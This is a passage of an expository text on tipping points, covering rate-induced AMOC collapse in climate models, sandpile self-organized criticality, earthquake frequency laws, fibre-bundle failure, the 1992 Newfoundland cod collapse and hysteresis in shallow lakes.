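In rate-induced tipping, a stable state exists throughout, but it moves faster than the system can follow. A small change to the fold equation shows how this works:

dx/dt = m − (x − s)²

Here s is a quantity that outside forces shift, and m stays at 1. Whatever the value of s, there is a stable state at s + 1 with a recovery rate of 2. Suppose that s rises at a speed r, and let y be x − s, the system's position relative to the moving s. Then

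dy/dt = m − r − y²

This is the original fold equation with m − r in place of m. If r is below 1, the system trails the stable state by a fixed distance. If r is above 1, it falls further and further behind. At r = 1.1, a system that starts in its stable state takes about 8 time units to reach the edge of safety. After that it will not recover even if s stops moving.

If r increases slowly from 0 toward 1, the system shows critical slowing down, because its recovery rate falls as 2√(1 − r). But if s is at rest and then starts moving at a rate of 1.1, the recovery rate stays at 2 until the change and gives no warning.

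Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found that the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) in a full climate model can collapse if carbon dioxide rises quickly, even at warming levels it withstands when the rise is slower. They raised carbon dioxide steadily to about four times its pre-industrial level at three rates. At 0.5 parts per million (ppm) a year, which took 1,750 years, the circulation stayed strong up to 5.5°C of warming. At 2.5 and 5 ppm a year, it began to collapse at about 2°C. Carbon dioxide has risen by an average of 2.6 ppm a year over the last decade, close to the middle rate.

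The difference comes from how the ocean's layers warm. Surface water in the North Atlantic can sink only if it is dense enough to join the deep current. Under slow warming, the surface and the interior became lighter at the same rate, and retreating sea ice and stronger evaporation helped keep the surface water dense. Under fast warming, the surface became lighter before the interior could adjust, so the surface water could no longer sink. In the fast runs, this happened about 100 years before the current fell below 5 Sv, so the onset could come long before most of the visible weakening.

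Van Westen and colleagues make a large correction to their model, adding 0.45 Sv of fresh water to the North Atlantic throughout the experiment, because they think the model's current is otherwise too stable. The model's tipping point under fresh water alone is about 0.5 Sv, roughly 65 times the present melt rate of the Greenland ice sheet, so all three runs started close to it. With a correction of 0.18 Sv, the current recovered in a moderate-emissions scenario in which it had collapsed with 0.45 Sv. They also don't call the collapses under warming "tipping points", since the current might recover after the year 2500, when the scenario runs end. A reviewer noted in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that the work uses mainly one model, though it compares others. The 2°C figure is therefore uncertain, but the runs give good reason to doubt that the AMOC has a fixed temperature threshold.

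### Which climate records are silent

Records often contain ambiguous evidence about the thresholds that people worry about most. The Amazon has a ratio of 1 to 4, at or just past the limit where comparing many places at once still had some skill, so satellite data on its patches of forest may contain a faint signal. For the AMOC, the temperature record since 1870 contains a trend, but several processes could have caused it. Measurements of the surface buoyancy flux could help to separate those processes.

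Ice sheets respond so slowly that a few decades of fluctuations contain almost no information about their stability. Rietkerk and colleagues instead recommend warning signs based on the mechanism of tipping, such as an ice sheet's height and meltwater flow. A lower surface sits in warmer air and melts faster, so height is part of the feedback that could carry the ice past its threshold.

Three kinds of climate threshold can leave a record with no useful warning in it. The first is a chance jump in a climate where no such jump has happened before, so the record has neither growing fluctuations nor past events to count. The second is a fast system that tips only because a slower one has already begun to tip. The third is a threshold in the speed of change, when the change is faster than any in the record. Even evidence from a hotter world can then mislead. In simulations, the Atlantic current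 stayed strong through 1,750 years of slow warming to 5.5°C, but collapsed at 2°C when carbon dioxide rose five times as fast.

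## Systems that produce events of every size

A count of past events is a poor guide to a threshold that a system has never reached, but a much better one when the system always stays close to its threshold and keeps producing both small and large events. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, argued that some slowly driven systems settle at a critical point without anyone setting the control parameter. They used a pile of sand as an example.

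The sandpile model is a grid of squares on which grains land one at a time. Manna gives the rule in its simplest form in *Sandpile Models of Self-Organized Criticality*. A square can hold up to three grains. When it gets a fourth, it topples and passes one grain to each of its four neighbours. Any grain that crosses the edge is lost. A neighbour that now has four grains topples in turn. The next grain lands only after all movement has stopped.

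In this invented example, a grain lands on the centre square of a 3 × 3 grid, which already held three.

| Row | Grain lands in the centre | Centre topples | Top middle and right middle topple | Top right corner topples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 3 2 | 1 4 2 | 2 0 4 | 2 1 0 |
| Middle | 2 4 3 | 3 0 4 | 3 2 0 | 3 2 1 |
| Bottom | 0 2 1 | 0 3 1 | 0 3 2 | 0 3 2 |

The avalanche involves four topplings and carries four grains over the edge. The same grain would have moved nothing if it had landed in the bottom left corner. A second grain in the centre would also move nothing, because that square now holds only two grains.

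### Why the pile returns to its critical slope

When the grid is nearly empty, most grains stay where they land and avalanches stop after a few squares, so little sand reaches the edge and the pile grows. When the grid is too full, avalanches often cross it and carry off more sand than arrives, so the pile shrinks. The pile settles where avalanches can only just reach the edge and one grain leaves, on average, for each grain that lands. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988), in *Self-organized criticality*, started one simulation from a flat surface and another with every square above its limit. The two ended with indistinguishable distributions of avalanche sizes.

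The control parameter is the average number of grains per square. The mass in a uranium tank changes only when a worker adds or removes solution, but in the sandpile the avalanches change the control parameter. *Colloquium* (2017) describes this as a feedback loop on two separate timescales, since sand builds up slowly and avalanches end quickly.

Only some squares in a critical pile are close to toppling. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) reports that the squares hold an average of 17/8 (2.125) grains, below the maximum of three. The emptier squares stop most avalanches.

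Avalanches in this state have no typical size. In the first simulations, the number of avalanches with s topplings was roughly proportional to 1/s, a power law with an exponent of 1, so avalanches of 100 to 200 topplings were about as common as those of 10 to 20. Manna cites later estimates of the exponent between 1.20 and 1.29, which would make the larger group half to two thirds as common as the smaller one. Someone who had recorded only avalanches of up to 20 topplings could use any of these exponents to estimate how often one of 150 would occur.

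This extrapolation works only up to a size that depends on the grid. Bak and colleagues found that the power law broke down at about 200 topplings on a 50 × 50 grid and at about 70 on a 20 × 20 grid. Avalanches of fewer than 70 topplings follow much the same power law on both grids, so a record of them doesn't show where it breaks down.

### From moderate earthquakes to large ones

Earthquakes are the best-known natural case. The Gutenberg-Richter law relates their number to their size:

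log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a region over some period, a depends on how active the region is, and b determines how quickly the number falls as magnitude rises. The value of b is often close to 1 (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026, *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*). When it is, each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer, so those of magnitude 7 or more are about 100 times rarer than those of magnitude 5 or more.

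Suppose a region has had 200 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in 50 years. The law predicts about two of magnitude 7 or more in the same time. If large earthquakes strike independently, the chance of having none in 50 years is about 14%. The 200 moderate earthquakes would still be good evidence that the region is unsafe, though a resident who counted only disasters might think it was safe.

The estimate gets less certain as it extends to larger magnitudes. Magnitude 7 earthquakes would come every 16 years if b were 0.9 in this region and every 40 years if it were 1.1. For magnitude 9, the same values give intervals of about 1,000 and 6,300 years, and the faults may be too small to produce an earthquake that large. Seismologists also use "tapered" versions of the law, in which earthquake frequency falls off faster at the largest magnitudes.

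The record shows how often large earthquakes happen but not when the next one will. Watkins and colleagues quote a 1989 argument by Bak and Tang that whether an earthquake keeps growing depends on minor details of the crust far from where it began. Predicting its size would therefore take extremely detailed knowledge of those distant places.

Earthquakes trigger others, however, so their timing is not completely random. Zhuang and Sornette describe a standard model in which a steady background of earthquakes sets off aftershocks, which set off more. The average number that one earthquake triggers directly, called the branching ratio, works like k in a uranium tank. If it were 0.8, each background earthquake would lead to five on average, including itself. A cluster of small earthquakes thus raises the chance that a large one will come soon. But in the model, each earthquake's magnitude is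 independent of what came before, so the model can't be used to predict which earthquake will be large.

### A test for whether the old rate still applies

Small avalanches in a sandpile come from the same regime as the large ones. But the small fluctuations before a bifurcation, such as the fold in a simple model of the Atlantic current, come from a regime that is about to end, so extrapolating from them gives the wrong answer, however many there are.

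One way to tell the two kinds of system apart is to divide the record into periods and compare the distribution of small events in each as the control parameter moves. A fixed distribution supports using the old rate, while a drifting one means the old rate is out of date and may show how close the threshold is. Once the sandpile has reached its critical state, its avalanche sizes keep the same distribution however much more sand lands on it.

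In a simple model of a fibre bundle, many fibres hang side by side and share a weight equally. Their breaking strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the load on each surviving fibre is x, the fibres weaker than x have broken and a fraction 1 − x are left. The bundle therefore carries a weight proportional to x(1 − x), which is greatest when x is 0.5. When one more fibre breaks, its load shifts to the others and breaks x/(1 − x) more of them on average. This average is the bundle's k, and it reaches one when the bundle carries the greatest weight it can.

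| Load on each fibre | Weight as a share of the maximum | k | Average number of fibres in a burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.40 | 96% | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 99% | 0.82 | 5.5 |
| 0.49 | 99.96% | 0.96 | 25.5 |

The bursts grow as the bundle nears failure, mostly in the last few percent of the weight. In *Burst statistics as a criterion for imminent failure*, Pradhan, Hansen and Hemmer calculated how this changes the distribution of burst sizes. Over the whole process, the sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 5/2, which makes bursts of 100 fibres about 316 times rarer than bursts of 10. Close to failure the exponent is 3/2, and they are only about 32 times rarer. In a simulated network of electric fuses, the exponent fell in a similar way, from 3.0 to 2.0. *Failure Processes in Elastic Fiber Bundles* (2008) adds that the burst size at which the distribution switches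 from one exponent to the other grows without limit as failure approaches, so it can be used to measure the distance to failure.

These results come from models. *Crossover Behavior in Burst Avalanches of Fiber Bundles*, which proposed the same signal, notes that engineers already monitored mine sounds continuously but knew of no sound pattern that indicated an imminent collapse.

### Power laws on the way to a breakdown

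The fibre bundle also shows why a power law is weak evidence that a system has settled at a critical point. The exponent of 5/2 comes from adding up the bursts from the whole process, many small ones at low loads and a few large ones just before the end. Sornette (1994), in *Sweeping of an instability*, argued that a notable share of the studies claiming self-organized criticality had actually observed this effect, in which a control parameter moves slowly toward an instability without returning. An analyst who fitted one line to the bundle's full record could easily mistake a system about to fail for one that will go on producing bursts at the same rate. Comparing early bursts with late ones avoids this mistake.

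The comparison can miss a breakdown, though. Sornette describes experiments in which researchers put composite materials under constant stress and recorded the sound of tiny cracks. The distribution of crack energies stayed the same throughout the life of the sample, so someone who looked only at the sizes of the cracks would have had no warning before the sample broke apart and released many times more energy than any earlier crack.

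The rate of cracking may be more useful. When engineers steadily raised the stress on composite pressure tanks for rockets, the tanks gave off sound energy in accelerating bursts. Sornette fitted a formula to these bursts that estimates when a tank will rupture, and he reports that the European aerospace industry uses the method routinely. The test should therefore cover how often small events happen as well as how large they are.

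For earthquakes, the quantity to watch is b, which measures how quickly they become rarer as magnitude increases. According to *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026), b falls in laboratory rock as stress rises, and researchers have reported a marked decline over about a decade near the starting points of the 2004 Sumatra and 2011 Tohoku earthquakes. At a b of 0.7, magnitude 7 earthquakes are only about 25 times rarer than magnitude 5 ones, so a forecast still using an earlier b of 1 would underestimate the rate of magnitude 7 earthquakes by a factor of about four.

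*Advance identification of where the 2026 Kumamoto earthquake would begin* (2026) reports a b of 0.6 to 0.8 around the starting point of a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Japan before it happened, and 0.9 to 1.2 afterwards. The low values appear in a record that begins in 2019, so they are better evidence of where an earthquake might start than of when. Another zone of low b, about 10 km across, remained just south of the part of the fault that slipped most, so researchers can check whether a later earthquake starts there.

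Other cases are less clear. *Models and Measures* describes an older study in which b rose above its usual level and then returned to it before several large earthquakes. *Spatiotemporal Analysis for Frequency-Magnitude Distribution of Earthquakes Across Mainland China* (2026) reports that b declined suddenly before the Wenchuan, Tangshan and Ludian earthquakes, but calls a change in b neither necessary nor sufficient for an earthquake. Most of this evidence comes from looking back at places where a large earthquake happened, so it has the same weakness as the searches of the Greenland ice core.

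### Dragon-kings and characteristic earthquakes

Any extrapolation from small events can miss what Sornette calls dragon-kings, which are outliers with a mechanism of their own. His best evidence for them is an experiment on epileptic seizures in rats, because the researchers used a drug to control how strongly brain cells excited each other. In nine rats on a relatively low dose, seizure energies followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest dose they could tolerate, smaller seizures still followed a power law, but there was also an excess of long seizures of a typical size. The low-dose record would therefore have been a poor guide to large seizures at the high dose.

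Sornette's financial example depends on what counts as one event. The Nasdaq share index falls by 10% in a day about once in four years, or 1,000 trading days. If daily falls were independent, three such falls in a row would have a chance of one in a billion, and a loss of that size should come about once in four million years. Markets have lost that much or more in three days many times in recent decades. He therefore counts an unbroken run of losses as one event. About 99% of these runs fit a single distribution, while a few, mostly the great crashes, lie far outside it.

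This is strong evidence against the assumption that losses are independent, but weaker evidence for a separate mechanism. Sornette says that no single method identifies dragon-kings and that analysts need several. With enough methods to choose from, someone is likely to find an outlier in most records. Outliers also help forecasters only if their precursors are visible beforehand, and showing that requires forecasts published in advance.

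Some seismologists have proposed a similar exception to the Gutenberg-Richter law. The characteristic-earthquake hypothesis holds that a fault, or a segment of one, tends to break in large earthquakes of about the same size, and that these happen more often than the number of small earthquakes there would suggest. In many versions, the large earthquakes also come at fairly regular intervals. If the hypothesis is right, extrapolating from small earthquakes would underestimate the danger from that fault. If the intervals are also regular, the time since the last large earthquake would help predict the next.

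The best-known test was at Parkfield, California, where seismologists used a sequence of six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 to predict in 1985 that there was a 95% chance of another before 1993. The next one came in 2004. Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012), in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884*, point out that researchers had picked the six from several catalogues without clear rules. The earthquakes that instruments recorded in the area from 1967 to 2005 fit the ordinary Gutenberg-Richter law, with no excess at magnitude 6.

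Kagan and colleagues also report that forecasts of large earthquakes around the Pacific, based on which segments had been quiet longest, did worse than forecasts that treated earthquakes as random. The Sumatra and Tohoku earthquakes each broke through several supposed boundaries between segments. The hypothesis can therefore underestimate the largest possible earthquake, and it wrongly implies that a region is safer after a large one, when the chance of another actually goes up.

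Some researchers still defend the idea of characteristic earthquakes. Sornette cites studies that found too many large earthquakes in narrow strips around three Californian faults, including the San Andreas. Critics reply that the excess disappears when researchers stop dividing the region into strips. *A Minimalist Model of Characteristic Earthquakes* shows that a simple model similar to the sandpile can produce characteristic earthquakes, so the mechanism is possible. Sornette predicts them where faults are similar and strongly affect each other. Researchers could test this by choosing such faults without looking at their earthquakes, but he said in 2009 that nobody had done so. Until someone does, the law is a safer guide for a wide region than for a single fault.

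### Doubts about self-organized criticality in nature

Even real sand often does not behave like the model. Bak and colleagues suggested that readers pile damp sand in a shoebox and watch it dry, which should produce slides of many sizes. Manna describes more careful experiments. In one, researchers slowly tilted sand in a rotating drum, and the flow did not show the predicted pattern. In another, they dropped sand onto a disc, and the avalanches followed the expected scaling for small piles but not for large ones. Rice between two glass plates matched the predictions better, but only when the grains were long.

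Watkins and colleagues conclude that the firm evidence for self-organized criticality comes mostly from computer models, and that solid evidence of scale-free behaviour in nature is limited. They also criticise treating any power law as proof of self-organized criticality. *Self-organization without conservation* (2009) lists other sources of power laws, such as repeated random multiplication and fragmentation. Researchers have never fully settled how avalanche sizes scale even in the original sandpile model. *Paths to self-organized criticality* disputes the description of the sandpile as parameter-free, because slow driving brings the pile to an underlying ordinary phase transition.

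Much of this criticism does not affect the earthquake estimate, because the Gutenberg-Richter law is based on counts of many earthquakes and does not depend on what mechanism produces them. But if self-organized criticality is the wrong explanation, seismologists lose a reason to expect the distribution to stay the same. A sandpile that drifts from its critical slope returns to it. Without a similar feedback in the Earth's crust, b could change and not return to its earlier value, so seismologists would have to keep measuring it.

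## The Newfoundland cod collapse and the catch rates that hid it

Measuring a system usually gives better warning of a threshold than counting disasters, but only while the link between the measurement and the system stays the same. Canadian scientists assessed the northern cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador every year, and one of their two main gauges was how much trawlers caught per hour of fishing. This catch rate stayed high while the stock shrank, and in July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which was about five centuries old.

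Northern cod gather to spawn on offshore banks in winter, then follow their food to the coast in summer. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) reports that boats took about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950 with no obvious sign of decline. European trawlers then began to fish the spawning gatherings. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992) reports that the catch reached 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to 139,000 tonnes by 1978. On 1 January 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast.

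### Quotas from 1977 to 1992

Canadian managers aimed for a fishing mortality (F), the rate at which fishing kills fish, of 0.2. Scientists assumed that natural causes such as predators and disease also killed cod at a rate of 0.2, in which case fishing would remove about 16% of the fish each year. The stock seemed to respond well. Its estimated weight rose from about 500,000 tonnes in the mid-1970s to 1.2 million tonnes by 1984, according to U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, and a government task force expected Canada's quota to reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987.

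| Year | Inshore catch (thousand tonnes) | Offshore catch | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 35 | 337 | 657 |
| 1978 | 81 | 57 | 135 |
| 1982 | 113 | 117 | 230 |
| 1986 | 72 | 179 | 266 |
| 1988 | 101 | 168 | 266 |
| 1989 | 103 | 151 | 235 |
| 1990 | 113 | 106 | 199 |
| 1991 | 60 | 90 | 190 |

Baird, Bishop and Murphy recount that government scientists realised in autumn 1988 that they had overestimated the stock. The fishing mortality rate (F) had been at least twice the target since 1977 and was now about 0.45, which removes a third of the fish each year. Meeting the target in 1989 would have meant a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 tonnes to limit job losses in a fishery that supported about 31,000 jobs, and boats caught 253,000 tonnes.

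The minister also appointed a review panel under Leslie Harris, which in February 1990 urged him to cut fishing mortality (F) to 0.3 at once and to 0.2 as soon as possible. He accepted its main principles but did not reduce that year's quota any further. In 1991 the boats caught about 40,000 tonnes less than their quota allowed. The government cut the 1992 quota to 120,000 tonnes in February and stopped commercial fishing of the stock in July.

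### Counting fish backwards

Scientists estimated the past size of the stock from the ages of the fish that boats had caught. Once nearly all the cod born in a given year (a year-class) have died, they can calculate how many there were by adding up the catches from that year-class and allowing for natural deaths. Younger year-classes still have survivors in the sea, so calculating their size also requires an estimate of how many are left.

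An error in the estimate of surviving fish causes a smaller percentage error as the calculation goes back in time. Suppose that boats took 10 million fish from one year-class in each of five years, and that 5 million survive. If a scientist estimates that 10 million survive, the present number is 100% too high, but the calculated number five years earlier is only 14% too high, after allowing for natural deaths. The method is therefore much better at estimating past numbers than present ones, but managers need the present number to set quotas for the coming year.

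Scientists used two indices to estimate how many cod had survived. One came from a research vessel that towed a standard net at randomly chosen places each autumn. The other was the trawlers' catch per unit effort, the weight of fish caught per hour of towing, which scientists assumed rose and fell with the stock.

Canadian trawler crews, who had taken over the offshore fishery, also became much more efficient between 1980 and 1985 as they learned the grounds and improved their equipment. Harris explains that scientists took the higher catch rates as evidence of a growing stock. A repeat of the calculation gave an F of 0.34 for 1988 using the trawlers' record from 1978 onwards, but 0.57 using only the record from 1985 onwards, after the sharp rise in efficiency. The stock did grow until about 1984, but more slowly than the catch rates suggested.

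### Hyperstability

Even a fleet with unchanging skill can report misleading catch rates, because trawlers don't fish at random. They go where the cod are densest. If the remaining cod keep gathering in a few dense groups, the trawlers can fill their nets there almost as fast as before. Hyperstability is the name for a catch rate that stays high while the stock falls. The usual formula is

catch rate = q × abundance^b

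Here q is a constant, and b measures how closely the catch rate follows the stock. When b is 1, the two fall in proportion. The table uses b = 0.3 and sets the starting values at 100%.

| Abundance | Catch rate if b = 1 | Catch rate if b = 0.3 | Share of the stock caught per hour if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 81% | 1.6 times as large |
| 20% | 20% | 62% | 3.1 times as large |
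| 10% | 10% | 50% | 5.0 times as large |

When the stock has fallen to a fifth of its original size, the catch rate is still 62% of its starting value. If crews also became twice as efficient in the meantime, the catch rate would be 23% higher than at the start. The last column shows a second danger, that each hour of fishing kills a larger share of the remaining fish as the stock shrinks.

Rose and Kulka (1999) found that as the northern cod stock declined, the fish gathered more densely and trawler catch rates rose.

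Hyperstability probably wasn't the main reason for the overestimate that scientists discovered in 1988, since the stock had not yet fallen far and growing fishing efficiency explains much of the error. Hyperstability did most of its harm in the last years of the fishery. In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) warned that people had drawn lessons from the collapse without checking all of them against the data, and said the blame placed on catch rates should be tested.

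### The records that gave warning

The research survey contained clear evidence that cod were disappearing from most of their range while the few dense groups remained, but the average catch that scientists used did not show it. Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, sorted the survey's tows by catch weight. Tows that caught less than 100 kg rose from 76% of the total in 1981 to 97% in 1992, while those that caught 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. Tows above 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992.

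Those rare large catches kept the average up. Suppose light tows averaged 20 kg, medium ones 200 kg and heavy ones 5,000 kg. The overall average would then have fallen by only about a quarter, from 134 to 98 kg, even though medium catches had become eleven times rarer. In a survey of 300 tows, four or five heavy ones would supply most of the fish, so the average would also depend heavily on luck.

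Inshore fishermen, who set traps and gillnets from small boats, were less able to follow the fish to their last gathering places. In *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*, Hutchings and Ferguson (2000) found that inshore catch rates fell by 40% for traps and 75% for gillnets between 1980 and 1991. Over the same period, the fishermen switched to larger traps and smaller meshes and left their nets out longer, so the number of fish within reach probably fell even more.

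The age of the fish was a third sign. Cod aged five or younger fell from 39% of the catch in 1984 to 25% in 1988, because the small year-classes of 1983 and 1984 had begun to enter the fishery. The total weight of the stock hardly changed, since the older fish were still growing.

Scientists had some reason to doubt the inshore evidence. The number of cod that came to the coast varied from year to year, and local fisheries had failed at times for centuries without a fall in the stock. Fishermen and scientists suspected that water temperature was the cause. The inshore catch also recovered from 72,000 tonnes in 1986 to 113,000 in 1990. The assessment included no index of inshore catch rates, and Harris recommended creating one. The percentages for traps and gillnets come from research published eight years after the closure, so managers in the 1980s had complaints from fishermen instead of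 a measured trend.

Other reasons are less defensible. Harris thought officials believed so strongly that the strategy was working that they did not treat the fishermen's growing scepticism as a warning. The 1986 research survey also produced unusually high numbers, probably because it took place at a different time of year. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* describes non-scientific influences on what the fisheries department told the public about cod. Even the review panel, which had studied the scientists' errors in detail, wrote in 1990 that the stock's survival was not under immediate threat.

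### Overfishing, cold water or natural deaths

The official account in 1992, given in the government press release *Northern Cod Moratorium*, was that the weight of the stock had fallen drastically in the previous 12 to 18 months. The winter of 1991 had been unusually cold, and some scientists suspected that the cold had killed large numbers of cod.

Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, tested whether more cod had died of natural causes. The earlier analysis had treated the survey's counts of ten age groups as ten independent readings. But if the net works unusually well one year, it catches too many fish of every age, so the ten readings share an error. When errors were assumed to be independent, the extra deaths in 1991 looked statistically significant. When Myers and Cadigan allowed for shared errors, the evidence for extra deaths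 disappeared. One version with independent errors also implied that there were three times as many cod in 1991 as in the mid-1980s, which they called completely unrealistic.

The result changed when they added data from 1993. Their model then estimated that natural mortality had risen by 0.86 after the start of 1991, which would raise natural deaths from 18% to 65% of the fish each year. They distrusted this estimate because the 1993 catch data were poor and the model still fitted badly. In every version, however, fishing mortality (F) was very high after 1987. In several versions F was about 1.0, a rate that removes more than half of the fish each year. They added that cod had supported catches of 200,000 tonnes a year between 1800 and 1950, when winters as cold as that of 1991 were common.

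Winters and Brattey (1998), in *Considerations on the Demise or Otherwise of Northern Cod*, defended the idea of a sudden loss. Myers and Cadigan's model requires the research vessel's standard net to have become three times as effective between 1987 and 1991. Trap catch rates in fishermen's logbooks rose over roughly the same period, and gillnet rates didn't drop sharply until 1991. Survey results kept falling after the fishery closed, which overfishing alone can't easily explain. Winters and Brattey thought some cod might have moved inshore.

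The trap evidence is weaker than it looks, because trap catches mostly reflect how many young fish are joining the stock. Sinclair (1996) estimates in *Recent Declines in Cod Species Stocks in the Northwest Atlantic* that the year-classes of 1986 and 1987 were larger than the three before them. Those young fish could have filled traps around 1990 while the older, spawning fish were disappearing. The objection about the research net is harder to answer, because cod gathering more tightly makes a random survey less precise but doesn't by itself make its average too high.

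Sinclair himself put more weight on the environment. Several cod stocks from Labrador to Nova Scotia declined together, and in four of them seven-year-old cod weighed only 52% to 70% as much in 1992 as in 1978. For the northern cod, though, he thought heavier fishing might have started the decline. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, examined six collapsed cod populations and detected no fall in the number of young fish, although their method would almost certainly have detected a drop of 20%.

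Unreported catches make these explanations hard to separate. Harris thought crews could be discarding more than 30,000 tonnes a year, and Hutchings and Ferguson estimate that unreported inshore catches may have tripled during the 1980s. A model that treats the official catch as complete will count these deaths as natural. Overfishing is the best-supported cause because F is high under every version of the test, and Hutchings considers it the only significant one. Cold water and slow growth probably made the stock less able to withstand overfishing, and natural deaths may also have risen somewhat after 1991.

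### Whether the cod crossed a threshold

For a fish stock, the counterpart to k is the replacement ratio, which is the weight of spawning fish that today's spawners will eventually leave behind, divided by their own weight. If the ratio is below one, the stock shrinks from one generation to the next. It can be estimated from Sinclair's figures for spawners and three-year-olds and the growth rates that Harris used. One three-year-old joining the stock every year supports about 2.3 kg of spawning fish when F is 0.2, but only 0.8 kg when F is 0.45.

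| Year-class | Spawning stock (thousand tonnes) | Three-year-olds produced (millions) | Replacement ratio at F = 0.2 | Replacement ratio at F = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 157 | 361 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 1982 | 466 | 353 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 1983 | 401 | 158 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1984 | 386 | 130 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1986 | 367 | 223 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1988 | 381 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The 1983 year-class was the first after Canada took control that would have failed to replace its parents even at the target rate of fishing. At a fishing mortality (F) of 0.45, every year-class from 1980 onwards fell short of replacement. These estimates are approximate because F varied, cod were growing more slowly by the end of the decade, and the data omit discarded young fish.

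Cod take about seven years to mature, so the spawning stock could stay near 400,000 tonnes for years after the cod had stopped replacing themselves. The 1983 year-class reached spawning age in 1990. Sinclair estimated that the spawning stock fell from 381,000 tonnes in 1988 to 196,000 in 1990 and 91,000 in 1991. The cod had therefore crossed a threshold, but crossing it led to a steady decline instead of a sudden drop. Much of the apparent suddenness came from the delay and the poor measurements.

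Hyperstability could have added a tipping point. Let N be the stock as a share of its unfished size, r its growth rate when small, and e the amount of fishing. A simple model is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N) − eN^b

When b is 1, more fishing lowers the stock smoothly. With e at 0.3r, the stock settles at 70% of its unfished size, and it reaches zero only when e equals r. When b is 0.3, the same amount of fishing leaves a stable stock of about 53% and a threshold at about 30%, below which the stock collapses. If fishing increases by just over 5%, the stable stock and the threshold meet at 41% and disappear, as in the fold equation. By then the catch rate would have fallen by only about 8%. A fixed quota has a similar effect, because the same tonnage is a larger share of a smaller stock. Real managers adjust their quotas, but boats still took 150,000 tonnes in 1991, more than the whole spawning stock.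 The catch could exceed the spawning stock because it included fish too young to spawn.

Fish stocks can also have a threshold because of an effect called depensation. Normally each fish does better when there are fewer of them, because each has more food. Under depensation, the population's growth per fish falls when numbers are low. For example, seals that eat 10,000 tonnes of cod a year would take 2.5% of a 400,000-tonne stock but half of a 20,000-tonne stock. If the effect is strong enough, a small stock will keep shrinking even when nobody fishes it.

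The earlier record gave no sign of depensation. In 1977, 84,000 tonnes of spawners produced 161 million three-year-olds, or 1.9 per kilogram of spawners. In 1983, when the spawning stock was almost five times as large, the figure was 0.4. The fisheries minister, John Crosbie, relied on this experience when he cut the quota in February 1992. He told reporters that the fishery had been in this position before and had recovered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada Slashes Cod Quota in Fishing Crisis*.

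But estimates of the spawning stock in 1992 range from 22,000 to 110,000 tonnes, so it may already have been smaller than anything in the record. Each kilogram of spawners was also producing far fewer young than in 1977. The stock had rebounded within a few years after 1977, but after 1992 it did not return to what Canadian scientists call the healthy zone until 2026, according to ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium*.

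## Hysteresis and irreversibility after a threshold is crossed

Removing the cause of a collapse doesn't always reverse it, as the northern cod's slow return after 1992 suggests. One possible reason is hysteresis, in which the control parameter has to go back well past the value at which the system tipped. A single equation shows how this works:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state variable and r is the control parameter. When r is 0, x can rest at −1 or at 1, and an unstable state at x = 0 separates the two. Suppose x measures a lake's murkiness and r measures its nutrient supply, on scales with arbitrary zeros. The table shows x as r rises slowly from −0.4 to 0.4 and then falls back.

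| r | x while r rises | x while r falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.2 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

As r rises, the clear state disappears in a fold at r = 0.385, and x jumps from −0.58 to 1.15. Lowering r back to 0.38 doesn't clear the water, because the murky state remains stable until r falls to −0.385, where x drops back to −1.15. Between the two folds both states are stable, so whether the lake is clear depends on its history as well as on r.

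It may also be impossible in practice to lower r enough to clear the lake. If the lowest r that anyone can achieve is −0.2, the lake stays murky, even though a low enough r would clear it. The alternative is to reduce x directly. At r = 0, x must fall from 1 to below 0 before the lake clears by itself. At r = −0.3, the murky state is at 0.79 and the unstable one at 0.34, so a push less than half as large is enough.

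### From a switch to an extinction

A chain reaction in a uranium solution is reversible because it dies out whenever k, the neutron multiplication factor, falls back below one. Operators can stop it by draining the solution or adding a neutron absorber. However, stopping the reaction does not reverse the harm it has already done. The reaction at Tokaimura stopped with all the uranium still in the tank, but two workers died from radiation exposure.

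Shallow lakes are the standard example of hysteresis, largely because of work by the Dutch ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues. Underwater plants keep a lake clear by holding down the mud and sheltering tiny animals that eat algae. If nutrients feed enough algae to shade out the plants, wind and bottom-feeding fish stir up the mud, and the murky water keeps the plants from returning. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its plants around 1970, when phosphorus rose above roughly 0.2 milligrams per litre. They came back in the 1990s, after phosphorus fell to roughly half that level. Managers elsewhere have cleared murky lakes by removing most of the fish, which changes the lake's state directly, but the lakes often turn murky again if nutrients remain high.

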